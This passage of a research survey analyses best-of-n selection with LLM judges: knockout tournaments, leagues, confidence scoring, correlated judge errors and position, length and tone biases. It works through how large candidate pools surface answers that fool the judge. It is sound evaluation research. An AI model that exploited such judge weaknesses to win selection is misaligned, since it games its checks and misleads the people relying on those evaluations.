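and w' is the remainder. In the first round, c' = 0.09 + 0.3312 + 0.0006, so correct answers rise from 30% to 42%. Judge-fooling answers rise from 1% to 1.8%. Repeating the calculation for each round gives the following results.

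| Candidates (N) | Pool contains a judge-fooling answer | One comparison: winner is correct | One comparison: winner is judge-fooling | Unlimited comparisons: winner is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 30% | 1% | 30% |
| 8 | 8% | 68% | 6% | 87% |
| 16 | 15% | 76% | 10% | 85% |
| 32 | 27% | 76% | 17% | 72% |
| 64 | 47% | 69% | 28% | 53% |
| 128 | 72% | 54% | 45% | 28% |
| 256 | 92% | 35% | 65% | 8% |

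With one comparison per match, the tournament's accuracy peaks at about 76% with 32 candidates and falls to 35% with 256, only slightly better than a single sample. Almost all the wrong answers are ordinary at first. Accuracy falls because the early rounds remove most of these, so a growing share of the wrong answers that remain are judge-fooling. In matches between a correct and a wrong answer, the judge is right 79% of the time in the first round, 51% in the fifth, 30% in the sixth and 11% in the eighth. Once this rate drops below 50%, each further round lowers the chance that the winner is correct.

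Someone who tested this judge on random pairs would measure its accuracy as 79% and have little reason to worry.

#### More judging and the scalar scorer

The last column assumes the judge compares each pair so many times that its preference always prevails. A judge-fooling answer then wins whenever the pool contains one, which happens 27% of the time with 32 candidates and 92% of the time with 256. Otherwise, a correct answer wins if the pool has one. Extra judging helps with small pools, raising accuracy from 68% to 87% at N = 8. But accuracy now peaks at about 10 candidates and falls much more steeply after that.

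The effect appears with just five comparisons per match, which raise accuracy from 76% to 84% at N = 16 but lower it from 76% to 73% at N = 32. Saving extra comparisons for the later rounds is efficient when errors are independent, but here it would add comparisons in the rounds where answers that fool the judge are most common.

A scalar scorer that always ranks judge-fooling answers first, correct answers second and ordinary wrong answers last gives exactly the results in the last column. While judge-fooling answers are rare, each doubling of the pool multiplies their chance of winning by nearly 2 with this scorer, but by only about 1.8 in the knockout with one comparison per match. The knockout fails more slowly because its judge is inconsistent, which also makes it less accurate with small pools. Adding random noise to a scalar scorer's scores would have similar effects on both.

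On this question, a large league will usually return a judge-fooling answer if there is one, because such an answer has a true win rate of 0.90, compared with 0.70 for a correct answer and 0.41 for an ordinary wrong one. A league is safer if the judge-fooling answer beats correct answers but has no advantage over ordinary wrong ones, because the judge-fooling answer's win rate is then 0.62, below that of the correct answers.

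### Confident wrong answers

Wrong answers that the generator is confident in can mislead confidence-based selection, much as answers that fool the judge can mislead a tournament. Kang and colleagues concede that self-certainty can be "skewed by samples with spuriously high confidence scores". If 1% of the answers to a question are wrong but score highest, and the correct answers score next highest, selecting by confidence gives the same results as the last column of the table. The score for a given text is fixed, so a correct answer cannot beat a higher-scoring wrong one by luck, as it can in a match.

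The problem could be worse in one respect than with a separate scorer. The model that makes the mistake also supplies the confidence, so the same wrong answer may be both common and rated with high confidence. Suppose the generator gives such an answer 40% of the time and a correct answer 30% of the time, and is always more confident in the wrong one. Selecting the most confident answer is then right 30% of the time with one sample, 12% with four and 2% with eight. Wahi's scorer that overrates the most common output fails in a similar way.

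Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, tested what confidence scores respond to. They sampled ten answers per question from three small open models on five reasoning benchmarks and chose among them by self-certainty, log-probability or entropy. They then recomputed the scores in ways that broke the links between reasoning steps. In one version, the model scored each step without access to the earlier ones. In others, they shuffled the steps or computed the scores with a much smaller model of half a billion parameters.

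If the scores depended on whether each step follows from the previous ones, these changes should have badly damaged selection. Kim and Kim report that accuracy fell by less than 1% on average, and conclude that the scores mainly reflect how fluent and familiar the text is. A wrong answer made of fluent, familiar steps could therefore score well even if the steps do not follow from one another.

Their results vary more than the average suggests. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy with Qwen3-8B fell from 52.0% to 45.5% when the earlier steps were hidden, and to 32.8% when the smaller model did the scoring. The GSM8K results are suspect because Llama-3.1-8B reaches only 30%, while Kang and colleagues measured 84% for a single answer from the same model. The two studies may have extracted or matched answers differently. The experiments support the view that confidence partly measures fluency, but on GPQA-Diamond,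 the harder test, it clearly carried other information too.

Reasoning at length may also make confident mistakes more common. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) reports that models were more confident in their answers when they reasoned first, and that the increase was larger when the answer was wrong. The proportion of wrong answers with high confidence rose for most of the models tested. The study measured confidence in a multiple-choice answer, so the result may not carry over to scores averaged over a whole text.

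A weighted vote can limit the damage, because one confident mistake has to outweigh several other answers. Fu and colleagues usually got the highest accuracy by keeping only the most confident tenth of the answers for the vote, but for some combinations of model and test, keeping a quarter or a half worked better. Confident wrong answers could explain these exceptions, but so could the extra noise in a vote among fewer answers.

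### The reply that comparing is easier than scoring

Advocates of tournaments accept that judges can be fooled, but argue that this happens less often when judges compare answers than when they check each one alone. For that reason, Chen and colleagues consider the league's assumption weaker than what best-of-n needs, such as a perfect verifier. They also expect the assumptions to hold on more questions as models improve.

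There is good evidence that comparison helps on average. In Landesberg's test with two answers per prompt, comparison nearly tripled the share of the possible gain that the judge captured. Guan and Du ran a cleaner test by using the same five judges in two ways. In one, each judge approved or rejected every solution separately, and the solution with the most approvals won. In the other, the judges compared solutions in a knockout. The knockout did better in all 15 combinations of generator and task, by 1 to 8 percentage points on the tasks with right answers.

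One of their examples shows why. The problem asks for the number of ways to arrange seven numbers around a circle under a rule about neighbours, counting rotations as different. One solution gives the correct answer, 56, and the other gives 8 because it doesn't multiply by the seven possible rotations. The mistake is easy to miss in a single solution, but four of the five judges preferred the correct one when they saw both. If answers that fool judges mostly depend on mistakes of this kind, comparison will make such answers rarer.

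However, when the judges answered only the general question of which solution was better, five times per match, the knockout did worse than separate approvals in all eight cases with right answers that Guan and Du tested. Some of the knockout's advantage therefore came from asking about particular aspects of a solution. A panel of judges with different instructions is probably harder to fool, but Wahi cautions that its members can still share a preference, for example for long answers or familiar phrasing.

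Measuring a tournament's assumption against a perfect verifier is also a problem, because best-of-n doesn't need one. Best-of-n only needs the generator to be able to write some correct answers that score higher than any wrong answer it can write. The league's assumption has the same form, with the win rate in place of the score. A win rate is also a single number for each answer, and Zhou and colleagues describe their Bradley–Terry ranking as a "soft verifier". So the reply depends on the empirical claim that comparisons give a number with fewer or rarer serious errors than the score.

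Average accuracy can't settle that claim. The judge in the worked example is right on 79% of random pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, but its knockout among 256 candidates returns a correct answer only 35% of the time. A judge with a 65% chance of being right on every such pair returns a correct answer 83% of the time, using the same pool and the same number of calls. Comparison makes large pools safer only if it also reduces the few errors that a wrong answer can reliably exploit.

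### Three claims about what happens to exploitation

People discussing tournaments and confidence often mix up three claims: that exploitation disappears, that it becomes slower or bounded, and that it moves elsewhere without decreasing.

Exploitation vanishes if a larger pool never lowers the chance of returning a correct answer. This is true of knockouts on questions that meet Chen and colleagues' assumption. For it to be true in general, there must be no question for which the generator can write an answer that fools the judge, which is very hard to establish. No comparable theorem exists for confidence scores.

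Exploitation takes more candidates to appear if answers that fool the judge or the confidence score are rarer than those that fool a reward model, or if the judge prefers them less consistently. In the worked example, suppose only one answer in 10,000 fools the judge, instead of one in 100. With one comparison per match, accuracy then peaks at about 98% with 256 candidates and is still 94% with 2,048, but falls to about 52% with 32,768. Someone who samples 32 answers would see almost no exploitation, even though accuracy still rises and then falls as candidates are added.

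Claiming that a selection rule limits exploitation is stronger than claiming that the rule delays it. No rule can return a judge-fooling answer more often than the pool contains one, but the chance that the pool contains one approaches 100% as N grows. A lasting limit therefore has to come from the rule itself. In a league, a judge-fooling answer that beats only correct answers may never reach the top. In a vote weighted only moderately by confidence or a judge's ranking, a rare answer gets too few votes to win, though this again works only when a program can tell which answers match.

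The argument about searching a pool implies that accuracy can fall whenever some answers fool the judge or are confidently wrong, but it doesn't establish how common those answers are. So it doesn't imply that accuracy will peak at a similar pool size as with a reward model and fall about as far, which we should see if exploitation only moves to the judge or the confidence score.

To tell these claims apart, researchers need to apply all the rules to the same samples, with pools much larger than the size at which a reward model's accuracy peaks. Guan and Du found no general decline in accuracy with up to 16 candidates, which is encouraging for pools of that size. But accuracy is still rising at 16 in the worked example with one comparison per match, and finding answers as rare as the judge-fooling ones in that example takes hundreds of samples of the same question.

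Researchers should also break down the results by question, because a gain on most questions can hide a steep loss on a few, as it did for the reward models that Yano and colleagues tested.

A more direct check is to take the wrong answers that win large tournaments and have the judge compare them with known correct answers in fresh matches. Answers that won by luck will lose most of these matches, while answers that fool the judge will keep winning. The judge's accuracy in each round is also informative, because the tournament's accuracy declines when the judge's falls below 50% in the late rounds. For confidence scores, the equivalent test is whether the most confident 1% of answers to a question are correct less often than the most confident 10%.

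## Do a judge's mistakes cancel when comparisons are repeated?

The knockout's guarantee improves exponentially with K, the number of times the judge compares each pair, but only if the comparisons are independent and each is more likely than not to pick the right answer. If the judge makes the same mistake every time it sees a pair, a majority vote won't correct it, however many comparisons it uses.

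Suppose three judges each pick the correct answer in 70% of comparisons between a correct answer and a wrong one. Judge A has a 70% chance of being right on every pair. Judge B is always right on 70% of the pairs and always wrong on the other 30%. Judge C is between the two, with a 90% chance of being right on 75% of the pairs and a 10% chance on the rest.

| Votes per pair | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
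|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 70% | 74.6% |
| 25 | 98% | 70% | 75% |

These judges look the same when each pair is tested only once. Judge C gains about 5 points from repetition and then stops improving. Extra votes correct its occasional mistakes on pairs it usually gets right, but they also remove its occasional correct verdicts on pairs it usually gets wrong.

The difference grows over a tournament. In the earlier pool of 32 with one correct answer, that answer has a 17% chance of winning the tournament with one vote per match, under either A or B. Under A, the chance rises to 41% with five votes per match and approaches 100% as more are added. Under B, it stays at 17% however many votes there are, even if the judge's mistakes fall on pairs at random.

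### Condorcet's jury theorem

In his 1785 jury theorem, the Marquis de Condorcet showed when a majority vote is more reliable than a single vote. Suppose each juror votes independently on a question with two possible answers and is right with probability p. If p is above one half, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right majority verdict, and the probability approaches 1 as the jury grows. If p is below one half, a larger jury is less likely to be right, so the best jury has one member.

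When a tournament repeats a comparison, the voters are separate calls to the same model. With the usual random sampling, these calls are independent draws because the model writes each verdict afresh. But each pair has its own p, and the theorem applies to each pair separately, so repetition pushes the verdict towards whichever answer the judge tends to prefer, even if it is the worse one. Chen and colleagues need p_comp to be above one half on every pair because extra votes make a wrong verdict more likely on pairs where p_comp is below one half.

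Over a whole test, these differences between pairs make the judge's errors correlated. If its first vote on a pair was wrong, its second probably is too. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this on a scale from 0 (every pair is equally hard, as for Judge A) to 1 (every verdict is fixed, as for Judge B). For Judge C, ρ is 0.57.

### What repeated votes from one judge add

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) estimates ρ for real judges by sampling each one several times on the same pairs. On LLMBar, 419 pairs designed to mislead judges, ρ was between 0.94 and 0.97 for judges from the open Qwen3 family and between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 judge's accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, a total gain of about eight pairs.

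They also predicted the accuracy of such juries. Predictions that assumed independent votes were typically off by 7.8 points on LLMBar and 9.3 points on a second test. A formula that uses ρ to set how much the judge's accuracy varies from pair to pair was typically off by less than a point. For a judge with 70% average accuracy and a ρ of 0.7, that formula gives an accuracy of 70.6% for five votes, compared with 84% if the votes were independent.

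Judges' verdicts have a random component that repetition can remove. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same two answers 50 times on each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's majority. Some of these flips may reflect the order of the answers, which varied at random between trials. The median across tasks was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, so the verdict was nearly fixed on about half of the tasks. It took 11 votes for a majority to match the 50-vote verdict 95% of the time, but Yagubyan did not check whether that verdict was correct.

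*Rating Roulette* (2025) reports a more favourable result from comparing judges' ratings with human ones. On average, the majority rating over three runs was more accurate than a single run. For two of the judges, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3, it was more accurate than even the best single run. So repetition can help, to an extent that depends on how many of a judge's errors are random.

### Pairs that allow only one verdict

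If repeating a comparison adds nothing, a selection rule has only one usable verdict per pair. *Noisy sorting without resampling* (Braverman and Mossel, 2007) studies this situation. It assumes that n items have a true order and that each pair is compared only once. Each comparison is right with probability at least 1/2 + γ, for some fixed γ > 0, and errors on different pairs are independent. The paper gives the example of a football league, where each result is a noisy sign of which team is better.

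If repeating comparisons cancels the judge's mistakes, as Feige and colleagues assumed, on the order of n log n comparisons recover the full order of n items with high probability. If it doesn't, no method can be sure of the exact order, since a single noisy verdict decides between two neighbouring items. Braverman and Mossel prove that an order which contradicts as few verdicts as possible still places every item, with high probability, within a constant times log n places of its true position.

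Large ranking errors are unlikely because each item is compared with many others. For the best-fitting order to put an item m places too high, roughly half of its comparisons with the m items in between must have come out wrong. Each comparison is more likely to be right than wrong, so the chance of this shrinks exponentially as m grows.

The same effect helps a round-robin choose among answers. Suppose again that one of 32 candidates is correct and that the judge has a fixed verdict on every pair. Of its verdicts on pairs that include the correct answer, 30% are wrong, and its verdicts between two wrong answers are random. A knockout picks the correct answer 17% of the time. In a full round-robin of 496 comparisons, the correct answer wins about 70% of its matches and each wrong one wins about 49%. By a normal approximation, the correct answer finishes first about 60% of the time.

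The league's advantage here depends on the judge's errors being independent across pairs. An answer that fools the judge breaks that assumption, because the judge's mistakes then all favour that answer. Braverman and Mossel's proofs don't require full independence, but they do require each comparison to be more likely right than wrong, whatever the other verdicts were. Once an answer has beaten several correct ones, we can't safely assume this about its next match.

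### Asking different questions

Guan and Du used aspect-wise tournaments to test whether five votes on different criteria do better than five votes on the same question. Besides testing Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.2 (results above), they sampled eight candidates per problem from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. GPT-5-mini judged the answers from Qwen3-8B and GPT-5.2, and Gemini-2.5-Flash judged those from Gemini-3.1-Pro. In a fifth test, the task was to find the best move in each of 300 positions from grandmaster chess games, and a chess program scored the moves in pawns.

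The version with five criteria had a better result than majority voting, a leading reward model and separate approvals by the same judges in 14 of the 15 combinations of generator and test, all except Gemini on legal chess moves. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME was 31.3% with the five criteria and 21.3% with voting. For the two larger generators, the lead over voting was statistically clear in eight of ten cases.

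Guan and Du also ran the tournament with a single general vote per match, which shows what repetition alone contributed. The table gives the gain in percentage points from each change.

| Test | Generator | From one general vote to five | From five general votes to five criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Gemini-3.1-Pro | +0.7 | +2.7 |
| AIME | GPT-5.2 | +2.7 | +13.3 |
| HMMT | Gemini-3.1-Pro | +2.2 | +5.4 |
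| HMMT | GPT-5.2 | +3.2 | +8.6 |
| HLE | Gemini-3.1-Pro | +0.7 | +6.3 |
| HLE | GPT-5.2 | +0.7 | +4.0 |
| Chess moves | Gemini-3.1-Pro | +0.7 | +2.0 |
| Chess moves | GPT-5.2 | +2.3 | +8.3 |

Repeating the general question helped every time, by 1.6 points on average. Varying the questions added another 6.3 points with the same number of votes on the same candidates. The general judge was weak with one vote per match. Its tournament raised the share of GPT-5.2 answers that name a legal chess move only from 57.3% to 59.3%. On the best-move test with GPT-5.2, five general votes again did worse than majority voting (1.52 pawns against 1.87). Overall, the general tournament did worse than majority voting in six of ten cases.

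Guan and Du attribute the gain to the variety of criteria, but they did not measure how often repeated votes make the same errors. The gain might also come from the criteria being better questions. For example, asking which solution contains fewer mistakes is more specific than asking which is better. The case for variety is supported by the fact that accuracy fell on all five tests when Guan and Du removed criteria one at a time, and no single criterion accounted for most of the drop. Asking the best single criterion five times would distinguish between the two explanations.

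#### Consistency and order

Individual judges had transitive preferences in 89% to 98% of triples of candidates, compared with 75% for a judge that decides by coin flip. This makes a ranking possible but is little evidence of accuracy, since a judge that always preferred the longer answer would be perfectly transitive. The combined vote was right in 78% to 92% of matches between a correct and a wrong solution, but this does not show whether its errors would recur in a rematch.

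The order of the answers caused errors that repeating the same prompt could not remove. When GPT-5-mini compared two GPT-5.2 solutions, it chose the second about two thirds of the time. Gemini-2.5-Flash also favoured the second, but only slightly. If every comparison ended in a preference, GPT-5-mini's rates would mean that swapping the answers changed its verdict on at least 28% to 36% of pairs, depending on the test. However, GPT-5-mini favoured the first answer when it compared Qwen3-8B's solutions on HMMT. Guan and Du therefore showed each judge the answers in both orders and kept the preference only if the two verdicts agreed. Otherwise they assigned the vote at random, which made the persistent error random.

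#### Formats, draws and remaining failures

On legal chess moves with GPT-5.2, a knockout reached 70.0% accuracy. Double elimination, in which a candidate is out after two losses, reached 72.3%. A Swiss tournament, which pairs candidates with similar records for a fixed number of rounds, reached 70.3%. These differences are no larger than the effect of the bracket draw, since accuracy varied between 68.7% and 71.3% over five random draws of the same knockout. On the best-move test, the knockout was ahead for GPT-5.2 and behind for Gemini.

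A full round-robin did better, at 75.7%, but took 28 matches instead of 7. A correct candidate was available on 80% of the problems, so the round-robin closed more than half of the gap between the knockout's accuracy and that maximum. Guan and Du conclude that the knockout captures most of the available signal, but the result also fits the argument that new opponents add information.

As with GPT-5.2, most of Gemini's failures on HMMT and HLE occurred because none of its 16 candidates was correct. This happened on 34% of the problems in both tests, while the tournament passed over a correct candidate on 6.5% of HMMT problems and 13.7% of HLE problems. For GPT-5.2 on chess moves, no candidate was correct 19% of the time, and the tournament passed over a correct one 8.7% of the time. Guan and Du found that unlucky draws and narrow votes in which the judges disagreed were recurring causes of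 the selection failures. Neither looks like a case of a wrong answer fooling every judge, but pools of 16 are too small to rule such cases out.

The study has other limits. The main experiments used generators and judges from the same family, and the Qwen3-8B results are only a partial check on this. Most of the tests had answers that a program could verify, and none involved code, summaries or long-form writing.

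### Using judges from different models

Varying the criteria relies on a judge making different mistakes on different questions, while varying the models relies on them having different blind spots. Chen and colleagues' mixed pair of generators and judges relied on the different blind spots, and using different models has become a common way to build panels of judges.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, using 100 human labels per item as the reference. If two judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, a panel of k judges carries about as much information as

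k / (1 + (k - 1)φ)

independent ones. The measured φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2. At this correlation, no number of further judges would bring the panel above 2.6. The majority was right on 72.0% of items, about the same as the best single judge at 71.8%, while independent votes with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Shared difficulty explained only a small part of the gap. On two similar tests, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points.

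The errors of better judges are not necessarily more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.56 between the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers, even though the three models come from different companies. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula above, the three models are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

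Adding eight other judges, five of them small open models, raised the panel's effective number of independent judges to 3.8 but lowered its accuracy from 93.3% to 91.5%. On a second test, where the three leading models were less accurate, adding the same judges raised accuracy from 68.0% to 71.3%. Weak judges add wrong votes as well as independence, and the formula describes only how much the average vote varies, so it can't predict which panel's majority will be right most often.

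A panel of judges can still help when their errors are correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels for online shops. Because their errors were correlated, the panel was equivalent to only 2.6 independent judges, but it still beat each of its members. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

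That seems to conflict with Guan and Du's result, where new prompts for one model helped a lot. The kind of prompt probably matters, since Guan and Du's criteria told the judge to look for different faults. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) kept the criterion the same and changed only the model. It took 84 cases that a cheaper specialised judge had confidently got wrong and gave them, with the same criterion text, to three language models. Of their 252 verdicts, 218 repeated the error, against about 121 expected. One possible explanation in the paper is that the criterion text itself points to a particular answer, so every judge that follows it departs from the human label in the same way.

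### Weighting judges by their reliability

If some judges are better than others, counting their votes equally wastes information. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, estimate each judge's reliability from its comparisons alone, without human labels. They extend the Bradley–Terry model so that judge k prefers candidate i to candidate j with probability

1 / (1 + exp(-(s_i - s_j) / σ_k)),

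where s is a candidate's strength and σ_k belongs to the judge. If two candidates differ in strength by 1, a judge with σ = 0.5 prefers the stronger one 88% of the time, and a judge with σ = 2 only 62%. A program fits all the strengths and σ values together. A judge whose preferences fit one ranking gets a small σ and more influence, while one whose preferences go round in circles gets less.

With eight small open models ranking summaries, the method reached a rank correlation with human scores of 0.505, compared with 0.494 for the same model without σ and 0.452 for simple averaging. Most of the gain over averaging came from fitting a ranking. The estimated reliabilities matched the judges' performance fairly well, with a correlation of 0.72. The method needs token probabilities, which closed models often don't provide.

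The method's main assumption is that consistent judges are accurate. A judge with a persistent preference for long answers is very consistent, so it would get a high weight. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that without labels, no method of this kind can distinguish a consistent, biased majority from a correct minority.

Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, used human scores to train a small model that decides how much to trust each of six judges on each example. The combined scores had a rank correlation with human scores 0.079 higher than equal weighting gave. The advantage over the best single judge was 0.042, which was inconclusive on the original ten test conditions, though an expanded set of sixteen showed a significant advantage of 0.039. The advantage over fixed weights that allowed for correlated errors was similar in size and also inconclusive on the original ten. This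 approach assumes that the labelled examples resemble the questions the judges will face later.

Other results suggest that weighting judges' votes has limited potential to improve a panel. Hossain and colleagues used small labelled samples to choose between majority voting and rules that discount redundant votes, and they ended up with majority voting on all eight outside datasets. Kohli found that standard weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even when given the correct answers. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items in the main test, so no weighting could have produced the right answer on those items.

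## Does side-by-side comparison weaken or strengthen a judge's biases?

Judges make some of the same mistakes because they share biases, which are preferences for features unrelated to an answer's quality. Some experiments found that a judge gives more weight to tone and wordiness when it sees two answers together. Others found that comparison reveals differences in quality that a judge misses when it scores answers separately.

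### Four biases and how an ordinary sample can benefit

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because it comes first, or second, in the prompt. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured it in 21 judges released between April 2024 and March 2026. They showed each pair of answers in both orders and calculated how far the share of verdicts for the first answer was from one half. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with human preferences between models' answers, the bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. If every verdict names a winner, a bias of 0.192 means that swapping the answers changes the verdict on at least 38% of pairs.

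The same judge can be nearly neutral on one task and strongly biased on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of only 0.041 on MT-Bench. When it compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), its verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs. It chose the summary shown second in both orders on 794 of them, and the one shown first in both orders on only one. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality. It could therefore be worst in a tournament's late rounds, where the remaining answers may be similar.

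An answer's wording can't help it benefit from position bias, because the tournament decides the order in which the judge sees the answers. If that order is random, the bias makes each match more random but favours no particular kind of answer.

Length bias is a preference for longer answers regardless of content. Norman and colleagues measured it as the correlation between the two answers' difference in length and the judge's verdict, and found a correlation below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They caution that they used only one prompt and one definition of the bias. The figure is also surprisingly low, because fuller answers to open-ended questions are often better, so even an unbiased judge would show some correlation.

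In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took the MT-Bench answer that a judge had ranked lower and instructed another model to rewrite it in denser, more elaborate language without changing the facts. Four open judges then switched to the rewritten answer in 35.2% of pairs on average. The rewriting changed vocabulary as well as length, so length alone may not explain the result.

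Tone had a similar effect. An assertive rewrite changed the preference in 35.5% of pairs, and a more polite and accommodating one in 34.9%. Tripathi and colleagues had each pair judged in both orders and combined the results, so position bias is unlikely to be the cause.

In any pool, some ordinary samples are wordier or more confident than others by chance, and a judge biased towards length or a confident tone will favour those samples.

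Judges can also favour their own writing. Researchers can measure this by checking whether a judge chooses its own answers more often than human raters choose them. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) note in *JudgeArena* that judges with open and closed weights both show this bias. It should matter less when every candidate comes from the same generator. In a mixed pool, a judge could favour answers from a model in its own family even when they are wrong. But if a judge favours its own writing because it favours text that is predictable to it, the bias could also affect its choices among samples from a single generator.

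### Experiments in which comparison amplified bias

In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) had several models judge pairs of answers in two ways. The judge either scored each answer separately, with the higher score winning, or saw both answers and chose one.

They used ordinary pairs of answers and misleading ones. The ordinary pairs came from 1,131 human judgments of first-turn answers in MT-Bench. The misleading pairs were the 319 adversarial ones in LLMBar, where one answer follows the instruction and the other looks polished but departs from it. The table shows how often the judge agreed with the human label. It leaves out Llama-3.1-8B, for which the paper gives two results for side-by-side comparison on the misleading pairs (48.6% and 61.4%).

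| Judge | Misleading pairs: separate scores | Misleading pairs: comparison | Misleading pairs: PREPAIR | Ordinary pairs: separate scores | Ordinary pairs: comparison | Ordinary pairs: PREPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 54.2% | 51.6% | 60.7% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% | 61.7% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 80.9% | 54.6% | 67.9% | 65.3% |
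| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% | 52.3% | 69.4% | 69.5% |

Every judge in the table did worse with comparison than with separate scores on the misleading pairs, and better on the ordinary ones. Ties account for some of the lead on ordinary pairs, because separate scores often tie when people had a preference. But comparison also did better by 4 to 12 points on a set of 358 ordinary pairs without ties.

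GPT-3.5-Turbo's 36% on misleading pairs is worse than guessing, so repeated votes would on average make its verdicts worse.

Jeong and colleagues compare the effect to a job interview. An interviewer who sees two candidates together may prefer the more fluent speaker, even if the other has stronger technical skills. Similarly, surface differences stand out when a judge sees two answers side by side, while a judge that reads one answer has little to check it against except the instruction.

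Their analysis suggests that the judge often identifies the flaw but gives it too little weight. They asked the judge to list both answers' strengths and weaknesses, then read 100 of the explanations that led to a wrong verdict. In 64, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the answer it chose.

PREPAIR, the proposed repair, has the judge analyse each answer separately in writing, then compare the two answers using both analyses. In one example, the instruction asks for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. One answer lists many applications, and the other describes a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5-Turbo chose the list because it was broader. With PREPAIR, it cited the instruction's request for one example and chose the vacuum cleaner.

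PREPAIR helps because the judge analyzes each answer separately. When Jeong and colleagues asked for the same analyses but showed the judge both answers, GPT-3.5-Turbo reached only 37.6% on the misleading pairs, compared with 54.2% under PREPAIR. In a tournament, the method needs only one extra call per answer, or 32 for a knockout with 32 candidates, because the judge can reuse each analysis in every match. But PREPAIR lowered the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini by about three points each on the ordinary pairs, and it hardly changed GPT-4o's results on either kind of pair.

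Tripathi and colleagues also ran their rewriting test with separate scores, and the preference changed in about 9% of pairs, compared with 35% when the judge compared the answers side by side. In a second test, they wrote pairs of answers that both met every formatting rule in the prompt, so the judge should have called them equal. Separate scores tied on 85% to 93% of these pairs, depending on the judge, while side-by-side comparison gave a tie on 2% to 7%. The judge had instructions to ignore length and position and could declare a tie.

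The 9% partly reflects how coarse separate scores are. A seven-point scale that often gives two answers the same score will miss small differences in style. Some of the 35% may have been reasonable, since many of the original MT-Bench answers came from weak models and a newer model rewrote them. Tripathi and colleagues did not check whether people also preferred the new versions.

Their most relevant result for selection avoids this problem, because a program could check which answer followed the formatting rules. When the worse answer broke one or two rules and had an assertive tone, comparison became much less accurate, while scoring each answer separately stayed about as accurate.

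Yagubyan found a similar pattern without any rewriting. On a ten-point scale, one judge's average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 points and the other's by 0.36, and neither difference was statistically significant. The same judges still picked winners when they had to compare the answers, but many of these verdicts flipped between trials. An unstable preference may therefore reflect a difference too small to matter.

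*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) summarises earlier work on both methods. In that work, side-by-side comparison made both people and models more sensitive to wordiness and tone, but answers written to attack the judge fooled it more easily when it scored each answer separately.

### Do stronger judges still show the effect?

Jeong and colleagues found that the disadvantage of comparison on misleading pairs shrank from 16 points with GPT-3.5-Turbo to 2 points with GPT-4o, a gap of about six pairs out of 319. The Llama and Qwen models that Tripathi and colleagues tested are also much weaker than today's best judges. But their 70- and 72-billion-parameter models changed their preferences about as often as the 3-billion-parameter ones, so size alone didn't remove the effect.

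Judges have since become much better at comparing answers when the difference between them can be checked. Norman and colleagues tested their judges on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of answers labeled for objective correctness, in subjects including mathematics and programming.

| Judge | Released | Position bias on MT-Bench | Agreement with the correct label on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.045 | 66.7% |
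| Qwen 3 8B | April 2025 | 0.192 | 64.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.004 | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 0.038 | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.083 | 81.2% |

The typical judge changed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of JudgeBench pairs when the order of the two answers was swapped. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, even though JudgeBench is the harder test. But GPT-5.4 had a larger position bias than GPT-4o, so newer models are not always less biased.

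These results make it likely that side-by-side comparison harms the best current judges less than it harmed the judges of 2024. They don't prove it, because Norman and colleagues did not compare the judges' side-by-side verdicts with scores the same judges gave each answer separately, and they did not test rewritten answers. They also switched off the models' built-in reasoning, which may have made GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro look weaker than they are in normal use.

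### Experiments in which comparison recovered quality

The strongest evidence for comparison comes from Landesberg, whose judge, GPT-5, captured only 21% of the possible gain when it scored four answers separately. The judge could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. In 99% of pools at least two answers tied for the top score, so picking the highest score often meant choosing at random among the tied answers.

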